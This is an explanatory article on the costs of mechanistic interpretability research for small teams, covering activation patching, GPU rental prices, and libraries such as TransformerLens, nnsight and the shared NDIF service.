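# Open interpretability tools and the cost of interpretability research for small teams

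## What interpretability research needs

Interpretability research examines the internal computations of AI models to find out how they produce their outputs. Most of it now concerns large language models, neural networks that take in text and predict what comes next. Developers design a training process, which sets billions of numbers inside the network. Nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network follows, and in almost all cases nobody knows it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. The network used a Fourier transform rather than carrying as a person would, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. With better knowledge of such mechanisms, people could monitor a model for signs of dangerous reasoning, change its behaviour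 by editing the mechanism responsible, or predict what it will do in untested situations.

Interpretability researchers need access to the numbers inside a model while it runs, which a chat window does not provide. This requires a copy of the model, hardware that can hold it and software that exposes those numbers. Large AI developers have all of this for their own models, but a university group, non-profit or start-up, with anything from one graphics processor to a few servers, has to buy, borrow or download it.

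### One prompt inside a model

Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a competent model continues with "Seattle". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Models split text differently, but one might split this prompt into nine tokens, with "Needle" becoming "Need" and "le". The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token in a table. This table is part of the model's weights (or parameters), which are numbers set during training that stay the same for every prompt. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes for one token at one point inside the model, and it changes with the text.

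Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers of the same design. Each token's list of numbers passes up through the stack, and every layer adds something to it. This running sum is the residual stream, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) pictures one such stream above each token of the input. A layer makes two additions. Its attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the stream above "le" can come to reflect that "Space" and "Need" stood before it. Its MLP sublayer (short for multi-layer perceptron, a small network within the layer) then works on each token's stream separately. If $x$ stands for the streams as they enter a layer, and $A$ and $M$ for what attention and the MLP compute, then the streams that leave it are

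$$x' = x + A(x) + M\big(x + A(x)\big)$$

apart from a rescaling step that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, also leave out of their version. The plus signs matter a good deal in practice. Since every component contributes by addition, a researcher can take the final sum apart again and ask how much each component did to favour "Seattle".

The model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last token, "of". Attention only runs backwards, so this is the only stream that can draw on the whole prompt. After the top layer, the model converts it into a score for every token in its vocabulary. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) treats this position as the natural place to look for any computation that depends on the full input. The paper studies Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of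 4,096 numbers. In a model of that size, a nine-token prompt produces 9 × 32 × 4,096 numbers, about 1.2 million, counting only the residual stream once per layer.

### What researchers do with activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether activations carry a particular piece of information. A researcher could train one on the stream above "le", and above the last token of many other landmarks, to see at which layer the landmark's city becomes recoverable. A high score shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

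To test whether a model uses the information in an activation, researchers intervene by changing the activation while the model runs and observing the effect on the output. Zhang and colleagues describe how Meng and colleagues (2022) scrambled the tokens of "Space Needle" so that the model no longer answered "Seattle", then restored activations from an undisturbed run to see which ones brought the answer back. This is a form of activation patching. The activations that mattered were those of the MLP sublayers at the landmark's name, earlier in the model, and those of attention at the final token, later on. Cruder interventions can also work. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) use Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone with permission can download its parameters. They set three neurons, which are single numbers inside one MLP sublayer, to the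 value 10. On the prompt "The truth is the", this inverts the meaning of the output, changing it from "truth" to "lie".

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to shift its behaviour, for example towards honesty. Researchers usually compute it by averaging the residual stream over prompts that bring out the behaviour, then subtracting the average over prompts that bring out the opposite.

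Dictionaries are useful when researchers don't know in advance what to look for, which probes and steering vectors require. A single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, apparently because networks store more concepts than they have neurons, so it is hard to identify concepts by examining neurons one by one. A dictionary is a large learned set of directions, and a small extra network, typically a sparse autoencoder, rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. With luck, one entry (a latent) is active on Seattle landmarks and on little else. Zhang and colleagues give the usual width of a dictionary as 16 to 128 times the length of the activation, or roughly 65,000 to 524,000 latents for an activation of 4,096 numbers. Whether latents match the units the network actually uses is unsettled, and Sharkey and colleagues list the weak theoretical basis of all current methods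 for dividing a network into parts among the field's open problems.

### What a project pays for

Interpretability research first needs access to a model's weights. Zhang and colleagues compare six families of methods for locating a behaviour inside a model, all of which need activations, weights or gradients (measures of how sensitive the output is to a small change inside the model). A commercial service that returns only text therefore supports none of them, however much the customer pays per query.

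The weights then have to fit in the memory of graphics processors, or GPUs, the chips that run most neural networks. In the common 16-bit format, each parameter takes two bytes, which sets the minimum memory a model needs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider models of up to 70 billion parameters feasible for laboratories with Nvidia's 80-gigabyte A100 or H100 cards; a model with 530 billion needs about a terabyte, spread over several machines. Teams without such cards can rent them. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an hourly price of $2.74 for actual transactions in mid-October 2026 and a median advertised rate of $3.53, from 36 listings by 34 providers. The minimum memory and the two prices give the following minimum costs for keeping a model loaded.

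| Parameters | Memory for the weights | 80 GB cards, at least | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 | $2.74–3.53 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 | $5.48–7.06 |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 | $30–39 |
| 530 billion | 1,060 GB | 14 | $38–49 |

Actual bills are higher, because activations also take up memory and a provider may rent out only whole servers. Prices have also been rising. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, while on-demand capacity sold out. The same budget therefore bought about 28 per cent fewer hours in March than in October. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that H100 rents have risen 35 per cent since January 2026, and that A100 rents have also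 risen, six years after the chip's release. These figures cover different kinds of contract, so they can't be combined into a single trend.

How many hours a project needs depends on the method. An intervention takes a separate run of the model for each thing it tests, so the cost grows in proportion to the number of tests. Patching the Space Needle prompt at each of its 9 tokens and each layer of a 32-layer model takes 288 patches. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B, on a machine with four H100s, at about a third of a second for a batch of 32 prompts. At that speed the sweep takes a minute and a half and costs 30 to 40 cents, even if the team pays for all four cards. Testing each of the 1.2 million numbers separately would take about 110 hours and cost at least $1,200, for a single behaviour in a small model. Researchers mostly avoid exhaustive sweeps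 and use cheaper approximations to decide where to intervene.

Researchers need software that gives them access to a model's activations. They get this access through hooks, which are pieces of code attached to chosen points in the model that copy or overwrite the activations there. Adding hooks to a model on one machine takes a few lines in PyTorch, a widely used open library for neural networks. It is much harder when the weights are split across several machines, because the experimental code has to fit the way the model is divided. Systems built to serve models quickly to many users, such as vLLM, did not give access to activations when Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed them in 2024.

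Some methods need dictionaries, but probes, steering vectors and patching all work without them. A team that uses dictionaries usually needs a separate one for each layer, and often for more than one point within a layer. Covering three points in each of 32 layers would take 96 dictionaries. Zhang and colleagues call the computing cost of training them a major barrier to wider use. A team can avoid this cost by downloading a dictionary that somebody else has trained, if one exists for its model.

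Interpretability research also needs labelling and evaluation, which are easy to leave out of a budget. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as breaking a network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. Training a dictionary completes only the first step and leaves tens of thousands of unlabelled latents. A person or another AI model then has to look at the text on which each latent is active, propose a description, and test it on new text. Probes need labelled examples before training can start, and badly chosen examples can produce a probe that detects something other than the intended property.

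All this takes skilled people. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* calls much of the research on toy models painstaking. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) judges current circuit-level analysis, much of it manual, to be intractable for the largest models and regards automation as essential. For modest models, wages are probably the largest cost. At the prices above, forty hours on one H100 cost between $110 and $141, less than most researchers earn in a week.

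Some evidence suggests that these inputs run short for research on large models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues identified the largest open-weight model studied in each of 184 interpretability papers. In 60.6 per cent of the papers published since February 2023, that model scores below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores 25 per cent. Far better open models came out during that period. They suspect that engineering and infrastructure are the obstacles, and *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* likewise holds that most academic laboratories cannot afford experiments on large open models. That seems plausible, but the count does not show whether researchers used small models by necessity or by choice. Small models are also easier to understand, so someone who wants a clean account of one mechanism might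 choose a small model on any budget. The papers also date from 2024 or earlier, before much of the present tooling existed.

### When a capability counts as a commodity

A commodity in the everyday sense is something people can buy at a market price from whoever happens to sell it. Applied to interpretability, the idea becomes a test with three conditions:

- a competent small team can get the capability at a price it can afford;
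- it can get it from more than one supplier;
- it can do so without the cooperation of the model's developer.

"Affordable" means that a team with between one GPU and a few servers can cover the costs, including wages. Having several suppliers protects teams if one withdraws, since even an excellent free service may disappear if it depends on a single grant and the grant ends. Open code also protects them, because anyone with the hardware can use it to set up a second service.

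Every open-weight model exists because a developer chose to release it, but a team is independent enough if the developer cannot easily stop it from studying the model. A company that publishes weights for everybody meets this standard, because it cannot easily stop a particular team from studying a copy the team already has. A company that admits researchers case by case does not, because it can still refuse any team, however many it invites. Gated downloads fall somewhere between the two. On Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, some developers decide which accounts may download their files, and the shared service that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues run uses those same permissions to determine who may experiment on which models.

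The test makes most sense when applied to one capability at a time, such as training a probe on a model with eight billion parameters or tracing a computation through one with 400 billion. Every input the capability needs has to pass the test. For example, cheap GPUs don't help a team whose method depends on a dictionary that its owner keeps private.

At the other extreme, some capabilities stay inside frontier laboratories, the few companies that build the most advanced models. Anthropic has an internal system called Garçon, which lets its researchers inspect and modify large models on a remote cluster. Outside teams cannot rent it. A team that wrote its own version still could not use it on Anthropic's Claude models at any budget, because the company does not publish their weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that commercial developers could let outsiders run experiments on closed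 models while keeping the weights secret, and encourage them to consider it. Many more people could then study those models, but each developer would still decide who gets access and for how long, so the arrangement would fail the test even if access were free.

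## Libraries for reading and changing a model's activations

PyTorch represents a model as a tree of modules. A transformer contains layers, and each layer contains an attention module and an MLP module, which hold the weight matrices. When the model runs, PyTorch calls the modules in order and passes each output to the next. Researchers attach a hook, which is an ordinary function, to one of these modules. Every time the module runs, PyTorch calls the hook and gives it the numbers passing through. If the hook returns different numbers, the rest of the run uses those instead.

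The experiment that turned "truth" into "lie" takes six lines of such code. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues attached their function to the last matrix of the MLP sublayer in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B. Just before PyTorch applied the matrix, the function set entries 394, 5490 and 8929 of the matrix's input to 10, for the final token only. The last line removes the hook, which would otherwise keep editing every later run in the session with no error message.

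### Activation patching on two prompts

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The landmarks' names should have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other. Suppose the tokenizer splits each name into three tokens. To find where in the model the landmark's identity determines the answer, the researcher takes the following steps (the scores are invented for illustration).

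1. Run the Space Needle prompt and cache the residual stream, which means storing it for every layer and token. Record the model's score for "Seattle" minus its score for "Paris", say 4.
2. Run the Eiffel Tower prompt unchanged and record the same difference, say −3.
3. Run the Eiffel Tower prompt again with a hook at one layer. The hook replaces the residual stream at one token, say the last token of the landmark, with the cached numbers from the Space Needle run. All later layers compute from the mixture.
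4. Record the difference once more, say 2.6.

The share of the gap that the patch has closed is then

$$r = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{Eiffel}}}{d_{\text{Needle}} - d_{\text{Eiffel}}} = \frac{2.6 - (-3)}{4 - (-3)} = 0.8$$

A value near 1 means that patching this one activation is enough to switch the answer, and a value near 0 means that it makes no difference. Repeating steps 3 and 4 for every layer and token gives the sweep of 288 patches described earlier. The interesting part of the resulting grid is where the effect moves from the landmark to the final token. Patching all the landmark's tokens at the very bottom of the model just amounts to retyping the prompt, and patching the final token at the very top just amounts to copying out the answer.

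Researchers also patch in the other direction, from the Eiffel Tower run into the Space Needle run, to see whether the model still gives the same answer without the original activation. The two directions can give different results. If a model stores the same information in two places, restoring one copy may bring back the answer even though overwriting one copy changes nothing.

In TransformerLens, the best-known library for this work, steps 1 and 3 look like this:

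```python
_, cache = model.run_with_cache(needle_prompt)

def patch(activation, hook):
    activation[:, 4] = cache["blocks.10.hook_in"][:, 4]
    return activation

scores = model.run_with_hooks(
    eiffel_prompt, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.10.hook_in", patch)])
```

The landmark's last token is number 4, counting from zero, because the library puts a start-of-text marker in front of the prompt by default. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, this marker causes most off-by-one position errors.

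The cache for nine tokens is tiny, but it grows quickly as the prompt gets longer. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists what users can store, including the attention patterns. These hold one number for every pair of tokens in each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer). A model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces about 16 billion such numbers on a prompt of 4,000 tokens. At two bytes each, they fill 33 gigabytes, twice as much as the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model. Users therefore name the activations they want to keep, or move the cache to the computer's ordinary memory.

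### Rewriting every model

Researchers have to attach a hook to a module by name, and developers name their modules differently. Llama models keep their layers under `model.layers`, while GPT-2 keeps them under `transformer.h` and uses one matrix for the query, key and value projections where Llama uses three. Code that patches activations in one model therefore fails on the other. Neel Nanda explains in the TransformerLens README that he wrote the library after he left Anthropic's interpretability team and found very little open software for examining a model's internals. He based much of its interface on Garçon, Anthropic's internal system.

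His solution was a single general transformer, called HookedTransformer, with a fixed name for every hook point. The library loaded a model by copying the model's weights into this transformer, so code written to patch GPT-2 would also work on Llama.

The library also simplified the weights as it copied them. Before each sublayer, a model rescales its residual stream to a standard size, which gives $\hat{x}$, and multiplies each entry by a learned number from a list $g$. The sublayer then applies a matrix $W$. Since

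$$W(g \odot \hat{x}) = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\big)\,\hat{x}$$

the library could multiply $g$ into $W$ in advance, which is known as folding. Many models also subtract the average of the stream's entries during rescaling, so anything a sublayer adds equally to all entries disappears before the next sublayer reads it. TransformerLens removed that part from the weights beforehand, which is known as centring. It did something similar to the output scores, because raising every token's score by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.

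These simplifications should not change what the model predicts, and they make it easier to work out how much each component contributed to "Seattle". But they do change the activations, so a steering vector or dictionary computed from the original model may not fit the simplified copy.

The design's main weakness was that somebody had to rewrite each new architecture inside TransformerLens, and any mistake made the copy a slightly different model. Jonah Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls this the library's biggest problem and says that support for new models lagged behind the field. Two years earlier, in *TransformerLens 2.0*, Bryce Meyer had already named missing models as one of the most common complaints he heard from users. Many people who wanted to add a model did not know how, and it was hard to ensure that the rewritten model's output matched the original's. Automated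 tests were hard to set up for families such as LLaMA, whose smallest model had seven billion parameters. At that time the library covered roughly two dozen model families.

### Wrapping the original model

Version 3.0, which Larson released in April 2026, leaves the model as it is. Its new loading system, TransformerBridge, runs the implementation in Hugging Face's transformers library, the standard open collection of model code, and attaches hooks to it under TransformerLens's own names. Each architecture has an adapter that translates between the two libraries. The *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide* lists an adapter's three parts: settings such as the type of rescaling, a table matching names (`blocks` to `model.layers`, for example), and rules for reshaping weights that the original implementation stores in a different layout.

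Contributors usually start from the adapter for the most similar architecture. They then run a tool that compares the wrapped and original versions of up to five of the family's smaller models. Users can also plug in an adapter from a separate package without waiting for the maintainers, as TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration* explains.

The first release covered 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. It couldn't split a model across several GPUs, which ruled out most models too large for one card. By June 2026, users could set the number of GPUs and a memory limit for each when loading a model, and could load models they had already compressed. Over the following months, the maintainers built a test for multi-GPU loading and fixed the bugs it exposed, according to the commit log in TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language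 models*.

According to the same log, 15,585 models were supported on 7 July 2026. "Supported" means only that an adapter exists for the architecture. The maintainers had verified 1,109 of those models, about 7 per cent, by running them against the originals. They did this on ordinary processors, which limited them to models of up to around ten billion parameters. For Llama 4, the 36-billion-parameter Seed-OSS and the MiniMax M2 family, they could test only miniature versions, mostly with random weights.

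Tests on tiny models can miss serious errors. The adapter for the model family that includes Trinity-Nano-Preview, a six-billion-parameter model from Arcee, had passed its tests on a tiny version with random weights. On the real model, folding the weights raised the average prediction error from 2.34 to 10.87, which is as bad as guessing evenly among more than 50,000 tokens. Folding is invalid here because the architecture rescales each sublayer's output as well as its input.

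Wrapping still involves some rewriting, because the bridge recomputes the steps inside attention for many models in order to expose them. For Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, it used Llama's method of encoding token positions, which put some output scores off by as much as 13.6. The maintainers have fixed both faults. A team working with an unverified model can check for other faults by running a few prompts through the wrapped model and the original and comparing the scores. It should do this with and without folding if it plans to use both.

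The bridge also keeps the original weights unless the user turns on a compatibility mode, so an analysis that relied on folding and centring can give different numbers after an upgrade without raising an error message. Users can't start a run partway up the model, because Hugging Face's code controls the order of the layers. In a patching sweep, the computation below the patched layer is the same each time, so skipping it would save about half the total computation.

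### Who keeps the libraries working

Upkeep depends on a few people. Nanda had stopped working on TransformerLens by the time Meyer, a software engineer, took over part-time in April 2024. Many proposed changes had long been waiting for a reply, and Meyer merged about 30 of them, from around 20 contributors, in his first month. Larson, also a software engineer, became lead maintainer in February 2026, when Meyer needed to step back before version 3.0 was finished.

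In 2025 the project asked for small sums on Manifund, where donors fund individual projects. It sought $10,000 for two months of Meyer's work on the bridge and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. A total of $30,000 would have kept Meyer on the library for the rest of the year. Nanda paid for the two months, and disclosed that he had created the library and that several of his own projects would benefit. Meyer later reported that full-time development had funding until the end of the year.

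At the H100 rental prices quoted earlier, $5,000 a month would pay for two or three cards running around the clock. The project maintained its library for the same amount. By one commenter's count, more than 500 public code repositories relied on it, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Those users got the library free, but any delay affected them.

When a library doesn't yet support a new model, its users can study an older, supported one, add the new model themselves, or rewrite their code for another library. The first option is the easiest, which may partly explain why so many interpretability papers used weak models when better ones were available. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspected that hardware costs were a reason. Nobody seems to have measured how much the lack of library support contributed.

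The bridge reduces the work of adding new models, and AI has reduced it further. In April, Larson was building a tool that would use Claude, Anthropic's model, to draft adapters. By the summer, Claude Fable 5 appeared in the commit log as co-author of dozens of them, though 484 known architectures still had none. The bridge also makes TransformerLens depend more heavily on Hugging Face. Version 5 of the transformers library alone required repairs in many parts of the code, and more such updates will come. Larson also intends to remove HookedTransformer in the next major version. Old projects will then have to migrate or stay on an old release, which will gradually stop working with newer models.

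### The alternatives

nnsight, by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, is one of several open competitors to TransformerLens. It works on any PyTorch network and keeps the developer's own module names, so a new model needs no adapter. However, experimental code may need changes to work on another model family. Users write their edits inside a block of code, much as they would change any list of numbers, and the truth-to-lie experiment takes three lines instead of six. nnsight runs the edits only when the block ends, which lets it send them to a remote machine. Values the user didn't save are not available afterwards.

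A researcher using pyvene describes an intervention in a configuration, and the library attaches the hooks. pyvene can also run on top of nnsight. baukit is a smaller set of tools for tracing and editing activations on a local machine. All of these use PyTorch. Penzai provides similar tools for models written in JAX, Google's alternative to PyTorch.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed four of the libraries on the same machine. The table gives the times in seconds, and the patching times are for a batch of 32 prompts.

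| Library | Loading Llama-3.1-8B | Patching GPT2-XL | Patching Gemma-7B | Patching Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 4.5 | 0.073 | 0.220 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 5.7 | 0.074 | 0.222 | 0.348 |
| nnsight | 6.0 | 0.073 | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| TransformerLens | 20.6 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.332 |

On the two larger models, patching takes almost the same time in all four libraries, as expected when running the model takes up nearly all of that time. TransformerLens is slower on GPT2-XL, which has only 1.5 billion parameters. It also takes about 21 seconds to load Llama-3.1-8B, while the others take 5 to 6. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues attribute this to the conversion of the weights.

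These loading-time measurements predate TransformerLens 3.0, which no longer converts weights by default, so the gap has probably narrowed. Fifteen seconds on a rented H100 costs only about a cent anyway, so a team can choose whichever library is more convenient. TransformerLens suits work that compares model families. It also suits beginners, since the ARENA tutorials use it to teach interpretability. nnsight is the safer choice for an unusual or very new architecture.

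Reading and changing activations passes all three parts of the commodity test when the model fits on the team's own hardware. The software is free, several independent groups provide it, and the team needs no developer's permission beyond the download. If all these projects closed, the team could still use PyTorch's own hooks.

### Which models fit on which machines

The minimum of two bytes per parameter given earlier is one case of a general formula:

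$$\text{memory} = N \times b + w$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $b$ the number of bytes for each and $w$ the working memory for activations and caches. The number of bytes depends on the format: four at 32 bits, two at 16, one at 8 and half a byte at 4. The next table gives the weights alone, in gigabytes, and the hardware needed at 16 bits, taking a server to hold eight 80-gigabyte cards, or 640 gigabytes.

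| Parameters | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Hardware at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | one GPU |
| 70 billion | 280 | 140 | 70 | 35 | one server |
| 405 billion | 1,620 | 810 | 405 | 203 | two servers |
| 1,000 billion | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 | four servers |

The last row now applies to a real model. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that Hugging Face added support for the trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 on 29 October 2026.

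TransformerBridge loads models at 32 bits by default. At that precision, an eight-billion-parameter model takes 32 gigabytes and will not fit on a 24-gigabyte gaming card, although it would at 16 bits. A 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits leaves only 20 gigabytes free across two 80-gigabyte cards, so three or four cards are more realistic. Methods that use gradients need much more working memory because they keep activations from the forward pass until the gradients have been computed.

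TransformerLens' *Releases* describes two more ways that older versions saved memory. Version 2.4.1 almost halved the memory needed to load a model, and version 2.5.0 added an option to load only a model's first few layers. That option would suit a team studying the early layers of a large model, but the bridge launched without it and still lacked it in June.

Quantisation, which stores the weights in fewer bits, saves the most memory. At 4 bits, a 70-billion-parameter model fits on one card with 45 gigabytes to spare, and the trillion-parameter model fits on one server. But the rounding slightly changes every activation, so the findings apply to the rounded model. To make claims about the original, a team has to repeat at least some of its measurements at full precision.

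At 16 bits, the two largest models in the table need more than one server, and the local libraries are no longer convenient. TransformerLens can divide a model among the GPUs available to one program, normally those in a single machine. To use several machines, a team has to fit its own code to the way the model is divided. For the trillion-parameter model, it also has to rent four servers at a combined $88 to $113 an hour.

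## Running experiments on shared hardware with nnsight and NDIF

A model with 405 billion parameters fills two rented servers even when no one is using it. Most experiments need the model for only a few seconds at a time, and researchers spend the rest of the day reading results and fixing code, so several teams could share one loaded copy. Northeastern University runs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) for this purpose. NDIF keeps open-weight models loaded on a publicly funded cluster, and researchers send it experiments written with nnsight.

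NDIF's users share one model, as users of a commercial chatbot do, but they want to read and change the numbers inside it rather than only send text. The service has to let them do this without spoiling anyone else's results.

### An experiment stored as data

PyTorch normally runs each line of code immediately. Inside an nnsight block, a line that accesses an activation returns a placeholder, because the model hasn't run yet. nnsight records every operation on these placeholders, and by the end of the block the record fully describes the experiment. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this record the intervention graph.

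Their definition starts from the model's own computation, drawn as a graph with two kinds of node. Variable nodes, the set $V$, are values, such as the residual stream after layer 10. Apply nodes, the set $A$, are operations, such as layer 11. Arrows run from each value to the operations that use it, and from each operation to the value it produces. The user's edit is a second graph of the same design, with nodes $V'$ and $A'$. Two sets of arrows connect the graphs:

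$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A' \qquad\qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

The arrows in $\mathcal{G}$ are getters, which take a value from the model into the user's edit. The arrows in $\mathcal{S}$ are setters, which take a value from the edit back into the model. Patching the Space Needle's activation into the Eiffel Tower prompt looks like this in the paper's notation:

```python
layer = model.model.layers[10]

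with model.trace([needle_prompt, eiffel_prompt], remote=True):
    layer.output[0][1, 4] = layer.output[0][0, 4]
    scores = model.output.save()
```

The model processes the two prompts in one batch, as items 0 and 1. A getter reads the residual stream at token 4 of the Space Needle prompt, and a setter writes that value over the residual stream at the same position in the Eiffel Tower prompt. Another getter collects the output scores.

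An edit cannot read the stream after layer 20 and write it into layer 5 of the same run, because layer 5 would need a value that the model can compute only after layer 5 has finished. The framework therefore forbids cycles. If a getter runs from $v_i$ to $a'_j$ and a setter from $v'_k$ to $a_l$, no path may lead from $a_l$ to $v_i$ inside the model, or from $v'_k$ to $a'_j$ inside the edit. As worded in the paper, this condition covers every getter and setter, which would also ban changing layer 10 and then saving the final scores, as the code above does. The condition makes sense only if it applies to each edit separately. To feed layer 20 back into layer 5, a researcher can save the value in one run and insert it in a second.

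The graph also manages memory. Each node keeps count of the later operations that still need its result, and nnsight deletes the result when the count reaches zero. Calling `.save()` adds an operation that never finishes, so nnsight keeps the value.

An intervention graph contains the names of modules and a list of operations on them, but none of the model's weights. nnsight can save it as a JSON file, which a team can keep under version control, publish with a paper, or send to any machine that has the model. A user can write the experiment on a laptop with a version of the model that records the shape of every matrix but none of its values. nnsight builds this version from a small configuration file on Hugging Face. It can also do a trial run using only the shapes, which catches errors such as adding two vectors of different lengths before the user sends anything.

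Because code inside the block does not run immediately, printing an activation there shows a placeholder, and some mistakes appear only once the real model runs. *vLLM-Lens*, which introduces a rival tool, reports that its developers found intervention graphs hard to debug.

### From the laptop to the model and back

In the code above, `remote=True` is the only difference between running the experiment on NDIF and running it on the user's own machine. With that setting, the request takes the following route.

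1. When the block ends, nnsight converts the graph to JSON and sends it to NDIF's front-end server.
2. The server puts the request in a queue and passes it to the part of the system that runs the chosen model.
3. A very large model sits on many GPUs, and each holds a slice of the weights, called a shard. The first shard receives the graph and sends a full copy to all the others. None of them starts until every shard has it.
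4. The model runs. Where the user's edit needs an activation that lies in pieces on several GPUs, NDIF gathers the pieces, carries out the user's operations on the whole activation, and splits the result up again so that the model can continue.
5. The first shard places the saved values in a store and notifies the laptop over an open connection. The laptop downloads them, and the user's code carries on as if it had computed them itself.

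Because of the fourth step, the user can write as though the whole model were on one GPU.

The server returns only the values that users save, so they can shorten downloads by finishing their calculations there. For example, the difference between the scores for "Seattle" and "Paris" is a single number, while the attention patterns from a 4,000-token prompt take up 33 gigabytes. Downloading those patterns would take about nine minutes at 60 megabytes a second, the network speed in one of the paper's tests.

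Users can also bundle many runs into one request, called a session, and use values from earlier runs in later ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give sample code for training a linear probe on Llama-3.1-405B this way. The probe trains on the server, where the activations are, and the user downloads only the trained probe.

### Sharing one copy safely

NDIF adds a user's hooks to the model for one request and removes them afterwards, so the next user gets the original model. A user who asks for the model's parameters works with a copy. Hugging Face's permissions also apply on NDIF because nnsight has to fetch the model's configuration from Hugging Face before it can send a request.

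Garçon, Anthropic's internal system, lets researchers attach any code to a model. Such code could overwrite the weights or read another person's data, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it unsafe for two users to share a model. Each Garçon user therefore needs a separate copy. Ten researchers with their own copies of a 70-billion-parameter model would need at least 20 GPUs, which would cost a total of $55 to $71 an hour at the rental prices given earlier. Sharing one copy would require at least two GPUs and cost a tenth as much. Anthropic may well find the extra expense worthwhile because its researchers can run any code they like on a model. A public service needs to restrict what code users can run because its users are strangers.

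The paper tests NDIF's speed but not its security, so it gives little basis for judging how well NDIF's protections would hold up against a hostile user.

In the published version, NDIF runs users' requests to a shared model one at a time, without reloading the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated between 1 and 100 people using Llama-3.1-8B at the same time on one 48-gigabyte card. Each simulated user sent a prompt of up to 24 tokens and asked for the output of one random layer. As one would expect from a queue, the median response time rose roughly in a straight line with the number of users, and response times became less predictable. The requests in this test were tiny, so a user waiting behind somebody else's long training session could wait much longer.

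The remedy, which the paper describes as future work, is to run several users' prompts through the model in one batch and apply each user's edits only to that user's part of the batch.

### How fast remote experiments run

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared running the same experiments on NDIF and on one's own machine. Both setups used the same type of machine, with four H100s. They tested OPT, a family of open models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, and timed getting the model ready and then patching one batch of 32 examples. The examples came from a standard set of sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The table gives times in seconds for six of the eight model sizes.

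| Parameters | Setup, own machine | Setup, NDIF | Patching, own machine | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.24 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| 2.7 billion | 1.87 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| 6.7 billion | 3.47 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| 13 billion | 5.97 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| 66 billion | 23.70 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 |

The paper concludes that remote execution is faster for models of about three billion parameters and up, which holds for a researcher who loads a model, patches one batch and stops. For the 2.7-billion-parameter model, setup and patching together take 0.85 seconds on NDIF and 1.99 seconds locally. But patching alone is slower on NDIF at every size, so all of NDIF's advantage comes from having the weights already in memory. Communication adds 0.3 to 0.6 seconds for models of up to 30 billion parameters and 0.85 seconds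 for the largest, an overhead the paper calls roughly constant.

Someone who loads a model once and keeps working with it therefore soon saves time by using their own machine, if they have one. The local machine catches up after about 11 batches with the 6.7-billion-parameter model and about 27 with the 66-billion-parameter model. For Llama-3.1-70B, which was timed separately and took 44 seconds to load locally, it catches up after about 114 batches. With Llama-3.1-8B, the 288 patches of the Space Needle sweep would take a minute and a half locally and nearly five minutes on NDIF if the researcher sent them one by one. Sending them as one session should remove most of the difference, though the paper gives no timings for this.

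These times also exclude any wait in a queue. But half a second rarely determines whether a small team uses NDIF. The alternative to waiting for NDIF is usually to rent or buy several GPUs and, for the largest models, to learn how to run a model across multiple machines.

Petals, an earlier open-source system, instead splits a model across volunteers' machines. Each volunteer hosts some of the layers, and the activations pass from one machine to the next. A researcher's own code stays on the researcher's computer. This keeps other people's machines safe, but for every edit, the system must send the activations to the researcher and then back into the model.

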